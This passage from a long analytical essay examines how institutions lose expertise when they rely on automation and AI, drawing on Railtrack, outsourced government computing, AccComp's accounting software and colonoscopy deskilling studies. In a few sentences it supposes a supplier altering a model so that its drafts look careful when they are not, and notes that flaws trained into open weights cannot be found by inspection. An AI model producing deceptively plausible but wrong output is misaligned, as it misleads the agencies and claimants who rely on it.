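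Railtrack's response to the crash is better evidence of how much expertise it had lost. It did not know how many other rails were in the same state. Two days after the crash it imposed 81 emergency speed restrictions on main lines, according to Railway Gazette's *Complex structure of Britain’s railway starts to crack*, and the total eventually passed 1,800. The disruption lasted more than a year, and train operators lost an estimated 19 per cent of their revenue in the first year. The crash cost Railtrack £733 million in repairs and compensation, which turned a profit of £199 million into a loss of £534 million, and by October 2001 it was in administration, a form of bankruptcy protection. A company that knew where its cracks were could have slowed the trains there and run the others normally. Railtrack had been too relaxed before the crash and was probably too cautious after it, as one would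 expect of an organisation that couldn't judge the danger for itself.

Kemp puts much of the blame on privatisation, which divided the trains and the track among many companies and left none of them accountable for how wheels and rails wore each other down. British Rail hadn't managed this well either, and had never mentioned rolling contact fatigue in its specifications for new trains. Railtrack lacked money, machinery and political weight as well as knowledge. Its successor, Network Rail, replaced and ground more rail than either predecessor, but with a 200 per cent increase in subsidy. Better engineers on Railtrack's budget might not have prevented the crash. They would more likely have improved the response, since finding out which curves are dangerous costs far less than relaying them.

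Having employees do the work doesn't guarantee that the institution understands it either. Network Rail had taken routine maintenance back from its contractors when a train derailed on faulty points at Grayrigg in Cumbria in February 2007. SHP's *Design flaw and inspection failure caused Grayrigg derailment* reports that investigators concluded Network Rail had "an incomplete understanding" of the design, maintenance and inspection of the bars that hold points in position.

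### Lessons from government computing

Governments lost expertise in computing in much the same way. *The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024), which draws on more than 45 interviews with officials, politicians and technology leaders, describes civil departments in Britain, America and Australia as leaders in large-scale computing into the 1960s. From the 1980s the three governments contracted out more and more of this work, sometimes whole departments at a time, and agencies often lost even the ability to be an intelligent customer. The largest British contract, which the tax authority signed with Capgemini and Fujitsu in 2004, was worth £10 billion and accounted for 84 per cent of the authority's technology spending.

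The results were poor. By 2009 only 0.5 per cent of the British benefits department's dealings with the public took place online, although more than half of its customers had broadband. Before 2010 many officials had no internet access at work and had to go home to see their own department's online services, which made it hard for them to judge what the department had bought.

Firms like Capgemini are called systems integrators because they make the parts of a large computer system work together. Brusoni and his colleagues used the same term for the engine makers, who bought in parts but kept the job of making them work together. The governments, by contrast, hired out the integration of their computer systems.

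Margetts and Dunleavy also cite an earlier comparison of seven countries, in which digital government made less progress where these contractors had disproportionate power. With seven countries, it is hard to say whether the contractors' power or the slow progress came first, since a department that is already weak may attract a dominant supplier. Officials also did some of the damage themselves, through bad judgement. As late as 2005–2007, top officials in Britain and Australia told Margetts and Dunleavy that online services should be basic, because citizens who had to pay taxes or claim benefits would turn up anyway. An institution needs people whose knowledge is current, which long service doesn't ensure.

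### How much expertise is enough?

How much expertise an agency's staff need when it uses AI depends on what the expertise is for. Suppose the southern agency decides 2,000 claims a week, and an experienced caseworker can decide 25 a week by hand. The agency would need 80 caseworkers to replace the AI completely, eight to decide only the urgent claims, say one in ten, and four to judge the AI's work by deciding a random 100 claims afresh each week.

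ONR's standard is mostly about judging, so four might satisfy it in an ordinary week. But ONR also has its inspectors consider whether a licensee that loses a contractor has enough competent staff to keep the plant safe, though not necessarily running, until it finds a replacement. A benefits agency can't stop serving its claimants in the meantime, so its nearest equivalent is paying the urgent claims.

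The agency could therefore employ eight experienced caseworkers, who would review the AI's decisions in normal weeks and handle urgent claims during an outage. That is a tenth of the staff it would need without AI. It would also need someone who knows how AI systems fail, though not how to build one, just as the licensee's staff needn't be able to do the contractor's analysis. On these figures, the staff view requires far fewer people than it seems to. An institution would need a larger share of its pre-AI staff if most of its work were urgent, as in an emergency department.

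### Staying expert without doing the work

Those eight caseworkers are experts because they used to decide claims all day. If they spend the next ten years reading drafts, they may stop being experts. Accountants at a Finnish firm found that they had lost expertise when they no longer had the software that had long done part of their job. Cohen and Levinthal give a further reason for concern, arguing that the ability to judge outside knowledge comes largely from doing related work oneself.

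The best reply is for the agency to keep some of the work for its own staff. Caseworkers reviewing a claim should decide it from the evidence before looking at the AI's draft. Eight caseworkers could do this for 200 claims a week, a tenth of the total, and new recruits could learn the job on these claims. Randomly chosen claims are mostly routine, so the agency should add difficult ones, including old cases that went to appeal. The engine makers similarly kept their engineers active in technologies whose products the companies bought.

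This means paying people to do work that the AI has already done, and any manager looking for savings will notice. Cutting these staff saves money at once, while the harm may take years to appear, as it did at Railtrack. ONR addresses this by requiring licensees to justify the size of their core capability and assess the effect of any plan to contract out major parts of it. Most agencies, courts and hospitals have no inspector who would object if they let their last experts retire. For them, the lack of anyone to make them pay for expertise is a bigger problem than the difficulty of keeping supervisors expert.

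### When the AI is better than any expert

Even if the AI makes fewer mistakes than the best caseworker, having her check it can still be useful if the agency uses her properly. The intelligent customer standard already assumes that the contractor knows more than the customer.

Suppose the AI decides 98 per cent of claims correctly and the caseworker 93 per cent. If she overruled it whenever they disagreed, accuracy would fall to 93 per cent. Her disagreement is more useful if it only prompts a closer look at the claim, such as a call to the claimant's doctor. In 1,000 claims the AI makes 20 mistakes. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, and each claim is either paid or refused, she will disagree with it about 87 times. She will be wrong in most of those cases, but they will include about 19 of the AI's 20 mistakes. The method fails if she learned the job by reading the AI's drafts,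 because she would then tend to make the same mistakes. This is another reason for her to decide claims before seeing the AI's decisions.

If the AI's reasoning goes beyond what any caseworker can follow, the agency learns little from a caseworker's disagreement. It can still judge some kinds of work by later outcomes. A hospital, for example, learns whether a tumour that the AI called harmless went on to grow. This is a good check, but it relies on the AI's record rather than on the staff's expertise in the task, so here the staff view depends on the results view.

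Staff still have to say what the institution wants, however good the AI becomes. An AI might predict fraud better than anyone, but that doesn't settle how many honest claimants the agency should keep waiting to catch one cheat. Parliament and the officials who answer to it have to decide that, and they need to know the work well enough to see that there is a choice to make.

Defenders of the staff view have no good answer for cases where the AI outperforms every expert, no later event reveals its mistakes, and people can't follow its reasons. The agency could use a second AI to check the first, but its staff couldn't judge the second one either, so they would depend on whoever controls the two systems.

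## The case that secure control matters more than who holds the skill

Suppose a second agency works like the southern benefits agency, where staff only approve the AI's drafts. Both use the same model and get the same results, and their caseworkers know equally little about the rules. But the southern agency rents the model from a supplier that can end the service at 30 days' notice, while the second agency keeps a copy on its own machines. The second agency seems to have something the southern agency lacks.

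An institution's hold on skilled people can be just as insecure. If a staffing firm employed all the northern agency's caseworkers and could send them elsewhere on Monday, the agency would have plenty of expertise but could count on very little of it. On the control view, competence is an institution's own when nobody else can take it away or turn it to other purposes, whether it lies in people or in software. Hospitals treat electricity this way when they keep a generator on site, although hardly anyone there could explain how it runs.

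### The doorkeeper

The argument draws on a dispute about political freedom. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that a person is free in a choice when nobody interferes with any of her options. He compared the options to doors that must all be open, including those she doesn't mean to use. Philip Pettit, who wrote *Group Agency* with List, thinks open doors are not enough. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, he imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never shuts one, she gets through only because he lets her. Pettit calls this standby control. He defines freedom as "non-domination", which requires that nobody have such control, used or unused.

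Pettit calls his theory republican because it goes back to the Roman republic, where writers held that a slave with a kind master was still unfree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* adds the case of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference. He is better off, but it would be odd to call him freer. An agency whose service depends on its managers staying on good terms with the supplier is in a structurally similar position, though it has far less at stake.

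Pettit describes three ways of interfering with an option: removing it, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person about it. A supplier could do each of these to an agency by switching the model off, raising its price, or altering it so that its drafts still look like careful readings of the rules when they no longer are. The control view therefore covers both withdrawal and compromise.

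How much one party dominates another depends partly on how easily it could interfere and how much it would lose by doing so. A supplier that would face a lawsuit and lose half its customers if it cut off a benefits agency has less power over that agency than one that would lose nothing. This also explains why caseworkers don't normally dominate the agency that employs them, since each can resign but they would have to act together, as they do in a strike, to dominate it.

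Some powers over an agency don't count as domination. In Pettit's example, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only at 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can refuse her, but he does so on her instructions and answers to her for it. A supplier that must keep running the version the agency chose is in much the same position. The encyclopedia names two ways to make someone less of a master, curbing his power and reducing other people's dependence on him. A strict contract curbs the supplier's power, and a copy of the model or a second supplier reduces the agency's dependence.

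### Why an agency's freedom would matter

Pettit's definition of freedom covers groups as well as people, and he allows that the dominating party may be a company. *The Domination of States* (2016) reports that he also applies the idea to states, which he says need non-dominating relations with powerful bodies, including transnational corporations.

People don't value an agency's freedom for its own sake, as they would a slave's. Pettit argues that a state's freedom matters because dominating a state means dominating its citizens. Similarly, a supplier that can change how an agency judges benefit claims has power over the people who live on the payments. This is a good reason to care about control in benefits agencies, courts and hospitals, but a weaker one in a firm whose customers can easily go elsewhere.

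Critics since William Paley in 1785 have suspected that non-domination just means being safe from interference. Pettit replies that a person who is safe because his master is kind still has a master. This reply is less convincing for institutions. If an agency can be 99.99 per cent sure of its AI supply, it is hard to see why the source of that certainty should matter.

The best answer is that the certainty may depend on how the agency behaves. An agency that fears losing its AI is likely to hesitate to fine the supplier or publish an unflattering audit, so it can lose some control even if its service is never interrupted. Its estimate of the risk also depends on who owns the supplier, and the present owners may sell the company. But a defender of the results view could count both problems as threats to reliable results, and then the two views would agree about most agencies.

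### Abilities that depend on someone else

The economists Foster and Handy (2008), in *External Capabilities*, describe a farmer who uses the internet to look up crop prices at nearby markets. He tells a friend next door, who can then also get a better price from middlemen. The friend has what they call an external capability, an ability he has only through a direct relationship with someone else. Similarly, a person who can't read may have "proximate literacy" because a relative reads to him.

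Foster and Handy count external capabilities as real abilities, though often inferior to one's own. A farmer's friend, for example, depends on the farmer's willingness to share, and the quality of any help depends on who gives it. An external capability can also affect whether people develop their own. It may meet someone's needs while he learns, or it may make learning seem unnecessary. Foster and Handy leave open which effect is stronger.

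They defined the idea for individuals and distinguished it from the abilities that people create by organising, which disappear with the group. Applying it to an agency therefore extends their work. The dependence applies well to an agency, which loses its ability when an AI supplier stops sharing, while the supplier, like the farmer, keeps its ability either way. The effect on learning also applies, since an agency that receives good drafts has less reason to train caseworkers.

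Foster and Handy had in mind informal ties such as friendship, which differ from an agency's purchase of AI tools. An agency can enforce a contract in court, whereas nobody can sue a friend for withholding information. A friend would probably give warning before moving away, though, even without having promised to. Foster and Handy also suggested that skills such as literacy might be easy to share and that higher-order abilities such as reasoning might not. AI that drafts reasoned decisions for anyone with access has made that limit doubtful.

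Their idea allows a middle position on rented AI, in which the southern agency can decide claims well but the ability is external to it.

### Four forms of access

How external the ability is depends on how the agency gets its AI. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training. Forms of access differ mainly in who holds the weights and whose machines run them. Legislatures and courts can restrict all four forms compared here.

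| Form of access | Who can switch it off | Who can change it | Who can see the data | Who can restrict its uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model behind an interface | The supplier | The supplier | The supplier, within the contract's limits | The supplier |
| Dedicated government version | Whoever runs the machines | The supplier, on agreed terms | The institution and whoever runs the machines | The supplier, on negotiated terms |
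| Open weights on the institution's own machines | The institution | The institution | The institution | The institution, within the developer's licence |
| Model the institution trained itself | The institution | The institution | The institution | The institution |

When the agency rents a model, every claim passes through the supplier's computers and the agency never holds the model's weights. The contract can therefore limit how the supplier uses its control over the model but can't remove that control. In *Governing with AI*, Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues write that suppliers control access, contract terms and operating conditions, and that governments often lack audit trails or explanations of how a model behaves.

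More than one company may also be able to cut off an agency's access to AI. Goodwin and Salem (2026) point out in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* that Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic, runs inside Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon products that US agencies use. An agency could therefore lose its AI because of a dispute between its supplier and a company that the agency has no contract with.

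A **dedicated government version** is a separate copy of the model that a supplier sets up for public bodies, usually with its own rules on data and use. The supplier can still switch the model off if it runs the machines, but not if the copy runs on a closed government network that it can't reach from outside. On a closed network, a dispute with the supplier wouldn't cut off the agency's access immediately. The agency would stop receiving repairs and updates, and would lose the right to use the model when the contract ended, but it would have time to find a replacement.

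A developer that publishes a model's **open weights** lets anyone download and run it. The developer can't take back the agency's copy or see the claims, and would struggle to find out whether the agency had broken the licence. The agency can keep the same version indefinitely, or train it further on its own cases. But the model comes with whatever flaws the developer trained into it, on purpose or by accident, and nobody can reliably find these by inspecting the weights. So even an agency that is certain to keep its model can't be sure that nobody tampered with it before it arrived.

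An agency that trains its own model no longer depends on that outside developer, provided it doesn't start from someone else's model, but it still depends on others for equipment. Tran (2026) notes in *Who Can Change Course?* that a model hosted at home may rely on chips, software tools or updates from elsewhere. If the supply of chips stopped, the agency could keep running its machines but couldn't replace them as they wore out.

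### Room to change course

Tran reviews 72 references on AI sovereignty, a term that usually refers to a country's control over its data, computing and technological dependence. Tran asks what institutions can do with those resources, particularly whether they can revise a decision to use AI. The review proposes five conditions for what Tran calls collective learning capacity. Institutions must recognise and retain relevant knowledge, pass it on to one another, protect people who raise serious challenges, authorise corrections, and keep a workable alternative.

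Tran develops the later conditions through two concepts. The first, **authoritative corrigibility**, is an institution's capacity to ensure that a well-founded challenge leads to a decision that can change what the institution does. The institution needs a way to record the evidence, a responsible authority that must give a reasoned and reviewable response, and the practical power to act on that response. An advisory panel isn't enough if its findings never reach the people who control the contract. An authority can keep the AI after a proper review and still satisfy the condition, as long as it gives its reasons and can revisit the decision.

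**Retained option value** is an institution's practical ability to change course after it has committed itself. It might modify the system, switch suppliers, return to a simpler process, or stop using AI while the service continues.

Tran illustrates the difference with two imaginary hospitals. At one, an oversight committee can order the staff to suspend an AI system, but the hospital has no safe way to carry on without it. The other could easily switch to a new system, but no one in authority has to consider evidence that the present one is wrong. Either hospital could have its problem even if it owned its model, so keeping outsiders away from a model is only part of controlling it.

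In the review, Tran also treats a tested move to another system, a funded continuity plan and retained expertise as stronger evidence of control than a list of other vendors or a contractual right to leave. Leaving a cloud provider can mean rewriting applications, transferring large datasets, replacing security services and retraining staff. An agency that can't afford all this gets little from a contractual right to leave. A domestic supplier may be no easier to leave than a foreign one.

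Tran acknowledges the review's limits. It doesn't cover the whole literature, and without a complete record of the search, readers can't fully check how Tran selected the sources. The five conditions are theoretical proposals, and no one has tested whether each is necessary or whether all five together are sufficient. The review also compares the United States, China and France using national figures on things like research spending and broadband, but these are very weak evidence of whether institutions can correct mistakes or leave a supplier. The conditions are sensible things to check in an agency, but there is no evidence yet that agencies that meet them do better.

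### When procurement makes policy

Goodwin and Salem of the Center for Progressive Reform, an American policy organisation, ask who inside government controls the AI. They argue that agencies typically buy AI for the general purpose of providing intelligence, whereas earlier contractors, such as the security firm Blackwater in Iraq, worked within fairly definite limits. Because people tend to trust AI's recommendations, staff gradually hand over more decisions. What the government does then depends increasingly on how the AI is configured, which agencies settle mainly through procurement.

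Procurement is less open than the usual ways of making policy. When a US agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments, and career officials do much of the work. Political appointees can more easily dominate a purchase, and the public may hear nothing about it.

Goodwin and Salem's main example is Anthropic's refusal to let the Defense Department use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The refusal led the department to label the company a supply-chain risk. They find it worrying that a company's resolve, rather than the law, stood in the way of autonomous weapons. They want Congress to bar contractors from providing AI for either purpose, or to require the department to certify that it isn't using it for them. In the long term, they want civil servants to design and build the AI that government needs.

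One dispute is weak evidence for a general shift of power into procurement. Legislation can also constrain procurement. In Goodwin and Salem's own example, Section 889 of a 2019 defence act restricted what the government could buy from certain Chinese companies, and agencies then wrote rules to carry it out. Their argument still exposes a gap in the control view. Even if a model were secure against every outsider, a minister and two aides could decide how it interpreted the rules, and it isn't obvious that the institution as a whole would then control it.

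### Owning a model that nobody understands

Suppose an agency installs an open model and the engineers who set it up then leave. No outsider can take the model away, but the remaining staff can't adjust it or tell whether it has started to go wrong. A defender of the staff view would say the agency owns software but has no capacity of its own.

Pettit's theory gives her some support. Pettit holds that people can be free in a choice only if they are able to make it, so removing someone else's power to block the choice does not free people who lack that ability.

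Defenders of the control view can reply that the model supplies the ability and the agency still decides claims well. That is true until the law changes or someone tampers with the model. The agency then needs people who can notice the problem and respond, which takes much of the knowledge that nuclear regulators expect of an intelligent customer. Without them, the agency wouldn't know it had lost control if an intruder redirected the model.

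Secure control therefore requires somebody who knows enough about claims to recognise wrong answers, even if the agency's staff couldn't decide thousands of claims by hand. With this requirement, the control view differs from the staff view mainly in how many experts the agency needs and what else it must have.

### The price of ownership

An agency may be able to rent a better model than it can own. Suppose the rented model decides 98 per cent of the southern agency's 2,000 weekly claims correctly, and a model the agency could run itself decides 95 per cent correctly. Using its own model would mean 60 more wrong decisions a week, or about 3,100 a year.

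Suppose also that each year there is a one-in-fifty chance that the supplier cuts the agency off for four weeks. If the agency has eight experienced caseworkers, they can decide 200 urgent claims a week by hand, leaving 1,800 more waiting each week. The cut-off would delay 7,200 claims, or 144 a year on average. On these figures, renting is much better even if a late decision does as much harm as a wrong one. Owning would do less harm only if the agency's model came within about 0.14 percentage points of the rented one, or if the cut-off were far longer or more likely.

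An institution can also lose access to a system it owns. Régis and colleagues warn that governments that build everything themselves risk slower innovation, less access to advanced AI and new single points of failure. In 2025 a fire at South Korea's National Information Resources Service disabled 647 government systems, though no supplier had decided to cut them off. Régis and colleagues recommend using several suppliers and making systems portable. They also suggest that governments buy AI jointly, as they did with vaccines, to win audit rights that none of them could get alone.

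Under the control view, the southern agency could rent the better model for daily use and keep a weaker open one installed, tested and ready. In a four-week cut-off, the open model would make 240 more mistakes than the rented one, but no claims would have to wait. With a one-in-fifty chance of a cut-off each year, that averages about five extra mistakes a year. Keeping the fallback ready costs money, but it makes the supplier's threat to leave much weaker. The fallback doesn't protect the agency if the rented model goes wrong and nobody notices.

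### When a supplier's refusal protects people

A supplier's restrictions sometimes protect the public. If Anthropic's refusal prevented mass surveillance of Americans, the public benefited from the Defense Department's incomplete control over its AI. Goodwin and Salem value career officials for similar reasons, recalling that a civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine. A department that replaced such officials with AI under its complete control would have fewer people who could object.

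Defenders of the control view can answer that capacity and legitimacy are separate questions, as Tran also holds. A supplier's ban makes a department less able to do something, whether or not the department ought to do it. The ban may not affect the department's proper work. If a supplier forbids a benefits agency to track claimants' movements, the agency can still pay benefits as well as before.

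That answer settles what counts as capacity, but it doesn't protect anyone from surveillance. Pettit accepts that a state with enough power to protect its citizens from domination probably has enough to dominate them itself, and the republican tradition's remedy is a constitution that divides power. A company's refusal to allow a use is a poor substitute, because the company can reverse it at will and citizens can't vote the company out. But where no law forbids a use, the company's refusal may be the only thing preventing it. A legislature that wants its government to have full control of its AI therefore has good reason to pass legal limits on its use first.

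## What happens when automation is withdrawn and nothing replaces it

An institution that loses its AI may be short of people, short of skill, or both. Without its address-reading machines, the US Postal Service would be short of people but not skill, since any of its workers can read an envelope. The southern benefits agency would be short of skill as well, because its staff have only ever approved the AI's drafts. While the AI is still working, an agency can count its staff but can't easily see how much skill it has lost.

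Evidence about such losses is scarce, partly because organisations rarely publish how they coped. *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) notes that public reports about Amazon's abandoned hiring tool explain why the company gave it up but not how its recruiters worked afterwards. One of the few detailed accounts of a withdrawal concerns ordinary accounting software at a Finnish firm.

### An accounting firm drops its software

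*Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied a firm it called AccComp, which had almost 1,000 employees and did other companies' accounts. The researchers found the case by chance, when three accountants they were asking about automation in general mentioned a program the firm had stopped using. They held 18 interviews with 16 people, two of whom worked for the program's supplier. Only three of the 16 had used both the old system and the new one. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) added later interviews, for a total of 25, and counted four people who had experienced the loss of skill themselves.

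The program handled fixed assets, which are things a company keeps for years, such as buildings, vehicles and computers. Accountants write off part of an asset's cost each year as depreciation. In Finland a company can write off different amounts in its accounts and for tax. If it writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts but claims only €15,000 against tax, somebody has to keep track of the €5,000 difference. These differences add up over several years and many assets, and a mistake becomes very hard to trace.

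AccComp's accountants entered an asset's cost and how they planned to write it off. The program then calculated both sets of figures, filled in the tax forms and supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. In 2018 the researchers wrote that the firm had used the program for over a decade, but their later paper gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015. In 2015 the managers moved all the firm's accounting to a single system that didn't have these functions, so the accountants had to do the work in Excel.

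The accountants had said what they wanted from the new system, but they couldn't ask for everything the old program did because they didn't know all of its functions. The people planning the change left out the function that allocated the depreciation differences to the assets, which they took to be a luxury feature. Nobody realised that these entries now had to be made by hand, so they weren't made. The firm found out when the figures in its balance sheets didn't match. By then, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues write, the entries had been missing for two years, though one accountant remembered noticing after one. A client asked how it could trust AccComp's figures, and an accountant thought the firm would have faced sanctions if it hadn't corrected them.

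Poor planning caused some of this trouble. The managers disregarded some of the accountants' requests, and a full list of the old program's functions would have included the missing one. But AccComp needed someone who understood the work to write that list, and it had lost the knowledge of its own needs that a smart buyer must have.

The case is also a problem for the control view. AccComp itself decided to give up the program and when to do it, rather than being cut off by a supplier. It had time to prepare but still didn't know what it was giving up.

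### Getting the skill back

The accountants began by studying the tax rules and the old program's manual. They could still open the program to look at past clients' records, so they compared its results with their own and tried to work out how it had reached them. They copied its tax form into Excel. They also solved difficult cases together and wrote manuals for colleagues. AccComp ran workshops and sent its accountants on chamber of commerce courses, which it now made compulsory. For the hardest cases it paid consultants from the company that had supplied the old program.

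By mid-2017, about two years after the change, the accountants' skills were clearly improving. One of them, who had previously handled fixed assets on the side, now spent most of her time on them. The accounting manager complained that the manual work took up nearly all of the firm's thin margins. But he thought his staff would now notice if a program produced a figure that made no sense.

An institution that lost an AI system might find recovery harder than AccComp did. AccComp's old program followed fixed rules, which the accountants could partly reconstruct from its results. A language model's way of reading a doctor's letter can't be copied into a spreadsheet. AccComp could also hire its old supplier. An agency might not be able to do that if it were in a dispute with its supplier, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. And the chamber of commerce could teach the subject because other people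 still knew it, which may not be true of a task that AI has taken over everywhere.

### How skill can fade without anyone noticing

In 2023 Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explained the loss with a feedback-loop model. The model starts with a tedious task. People can make the task easier by paying close attention to it until they become good at it, which takes time, or by leaving it to a machine, which helps immediately.

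When AccComp's accountants left the work to the program, they made fewer errors and received fewer queries from the tax office. They became complacent, assuming all was well without checking. One of them, whom the researchers call Sue, said there had been no danger because the program worked.

According to the model, complacency weakens three habits that keep people skilled: following what the machine is doing, keeping up with the subject, and checking the results. All three weakened at AccComp. The accountants rarely opened the part of the program that explained its calculations. Amy often stopped listening in training sessions on new tax rules, because the supplier would build the rules into the program anyway. When the tax office asked Mary a question, she pasted in the answer the program gave her.

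As these habits weaken, people forget what they knew and don't learn what has changed. Doing the task unaided then becomes harder, which gives them another reason to rely on the machine.

A similar loop affects the firm as a whole. AccComp had a safeguard, a "key user" accountant who attended outside training and passed on the new rules to the others. But the program saved time and caused no visible problems, so managers saw little reason to enforce the arrangement. They encouraged the other accountants to attend training but didn't require it, and nobody tested what they knew. The key user disliked the decision to drop the program and left soon afterwards, when the firm most needed that knowledge.

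Neither staff nor managers noticed the problem because the work kept coming out right. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes a similar effect called "masking", in which managers see good output and conclude that the organisation no longer needs the skill behind it. He argues that they may then hire fewer beginners, causing the skill to decline. His paper reviews existing research and has no new data on how often this happens.

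In the model, reliability seems to have a drawback as well as benefits. AccComp's accountants stopped checking the program because it was so reliable, yet on the results view, a more reliable system gives an institution a stronger claim to the capacity as its own. Even the program's explanations may have done some harm, since the accountants felt safe knowing they could consult them but didn't do so.

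The evidence behind the model is thin. The researchers never measured anyone's skill before or after the change. They relied on what a few people at one firm remembered, and people who dislike a new system may remember the old one as better than it was. Professional accountants who reviewed the model found it useful and relevant to their work. Their response suggests the model is plausible but doesn't test it. The missing entries are stronger evidence than the recollections, because they show that people responsible for the work didn't know part of it existed.

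### Losing a skill and never learning it

In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues noticed a difference between two employees at AccComp, a firm that had automated its fixed-asset accounting. Sue had done the work by hand before the program arrived, and she forgot how. Amy joined at about the time the program was introduced and never learned the harder parts. The difference matters for recovery because Sue needed to refresh skills she once had, while Amy needed someone to teach her those parts for the first time.

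An institution can lose most of its ability to work without AI through ordinary turnover, even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose an agency with 40 caseworkers introduces AI, and each year a tenth of the staff leave and are replaced by people who have only worked with it. After ten years, about 14 of the 40 will have decided claims without AI, and after 20 years, about five.

AI can interfere with learning. In January 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published an experiment with programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, 52 developers took part, and those who had AI write their code scored 17 percentage points lower on a test of understanding than those who worked without it. Developers who asked the AI for explanations did better. The test measured only what people picked up while learning something new,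 so it doesn't show whether they would have caught up after a few months in a job.

A study of medical training points the other way. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the records of six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, but the AI marked suspicious spots on the screen while the trainees were looking at them, so it may have been partly teaching them. AccComp's accountants could learn very little from their program because it produced a finished form.

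### Doctors with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence from AI itself concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

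The 19 doctors had been in practice for more than 27 years on average. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations. The drop of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Something other than lost skill might have caused the drop in the detection rate. The researchers did not compare these centres with similar ones that had no AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which tends to lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which tends to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Rosenbluth reports in *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* that the doctors did about twice as many colonoscopies after the AI arrived, so they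 may have given each one less attention.

Detection was also low on the days with AI. Centrum.cz's *Lékaři po používání AI přehlíželi o 20 % více nádorů* gives a rate of 25.3 per cent, below the 28.4 per cent the doctors achieved before they had any AI. Their skill may have declined, with the AI making up for only part of the loss, or heavier workloads or a change in patients may have lowered detection on both kinds of day. The published figures fit either explanation.

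Three months seems a short time for such experienced doctors to lose an ability. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI to mark the screen. Romańczyk said the team couldn't tell whether doctors saw less without the AI or examined patients differently, and the team didn't check whether the drop reversed. A changed habit would be easier to correct than a lost ability, but patients would be just as badly off in the meantime.

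A Norwegian trial found no such drop. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then after its removal. This design is closer to a real withdrawal than the Polish study, in which the doctors knew that the AI would soon be back on. The trial counted examinations in which doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, whether or not it was an adenoma, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

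| Doctors in the Norwegian trial | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the doctors had neither gained nor lost skill. But this finding is very uncertain. For the experienced doctors, the results fit anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The AI made no clear difference to the experienced doctors while they had it, so they may never have relied on it.

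These studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use harms experienced doctors. They also concern a mild form of automation, in which the doctor still holds the camera, looks at the screen and removes the growth. The accountants had handed over the whole task for years, as the southern agency's caseworkers have.

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT is an even weaker test, because ChatGPT had been available for only four months when it began, which left little time for anyone to forget how to work without it. The service was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks from the end of March 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools to bypass the block also rose, so some of the recovery may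 have come from people regaining access.

### What keeps a skill alive

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer than most employers. Pilots receive special training to keep up their skills despite using autopilot, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in suitable conditions.

Practice may protect some parts of a skill better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls, even if they had rarely practised. They had more trouble with thinking tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while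 the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks. In a benefits agency, the equivalent task is working out what the evidence proves, so caseworkers who practise only filling in forms by hand will miss the practice they most need.

In the Polish study, doctors did nearly half of the examinations without the AI after it arrived, which is far more unaided practice than most institutions would pay for. If their skill really did decline, regular practice didn't prevent it. They may also have needed feedback, since a doctor who misses a growth doesn't usually find out. A hospital could provide feedback by recording some unaided examinations and running the AI on the recordings.

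Drills cause little disruption by comparison. Suppose the southern agency had kept eight experienced caseworkers and switched its AI off for one day every three months. It decides 400 claims on a normal day, and the eight could decide 40 by hand, enough to cover the urgent ones. The other 360 would wait a day. The agency would learn whether its emergency plan worked and which jobs the AI had been doing without the staff's knowledge.

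A one-day drill would probably not have helped AccComp, because the missing entries were noticed only much later, in the balance sheets. To find a gap like that, staff have to work through some cases from beginning to end without the automation, including the annual steps. AccComp could have done one client's fixed assets by hand each year and compared the results with the program's.

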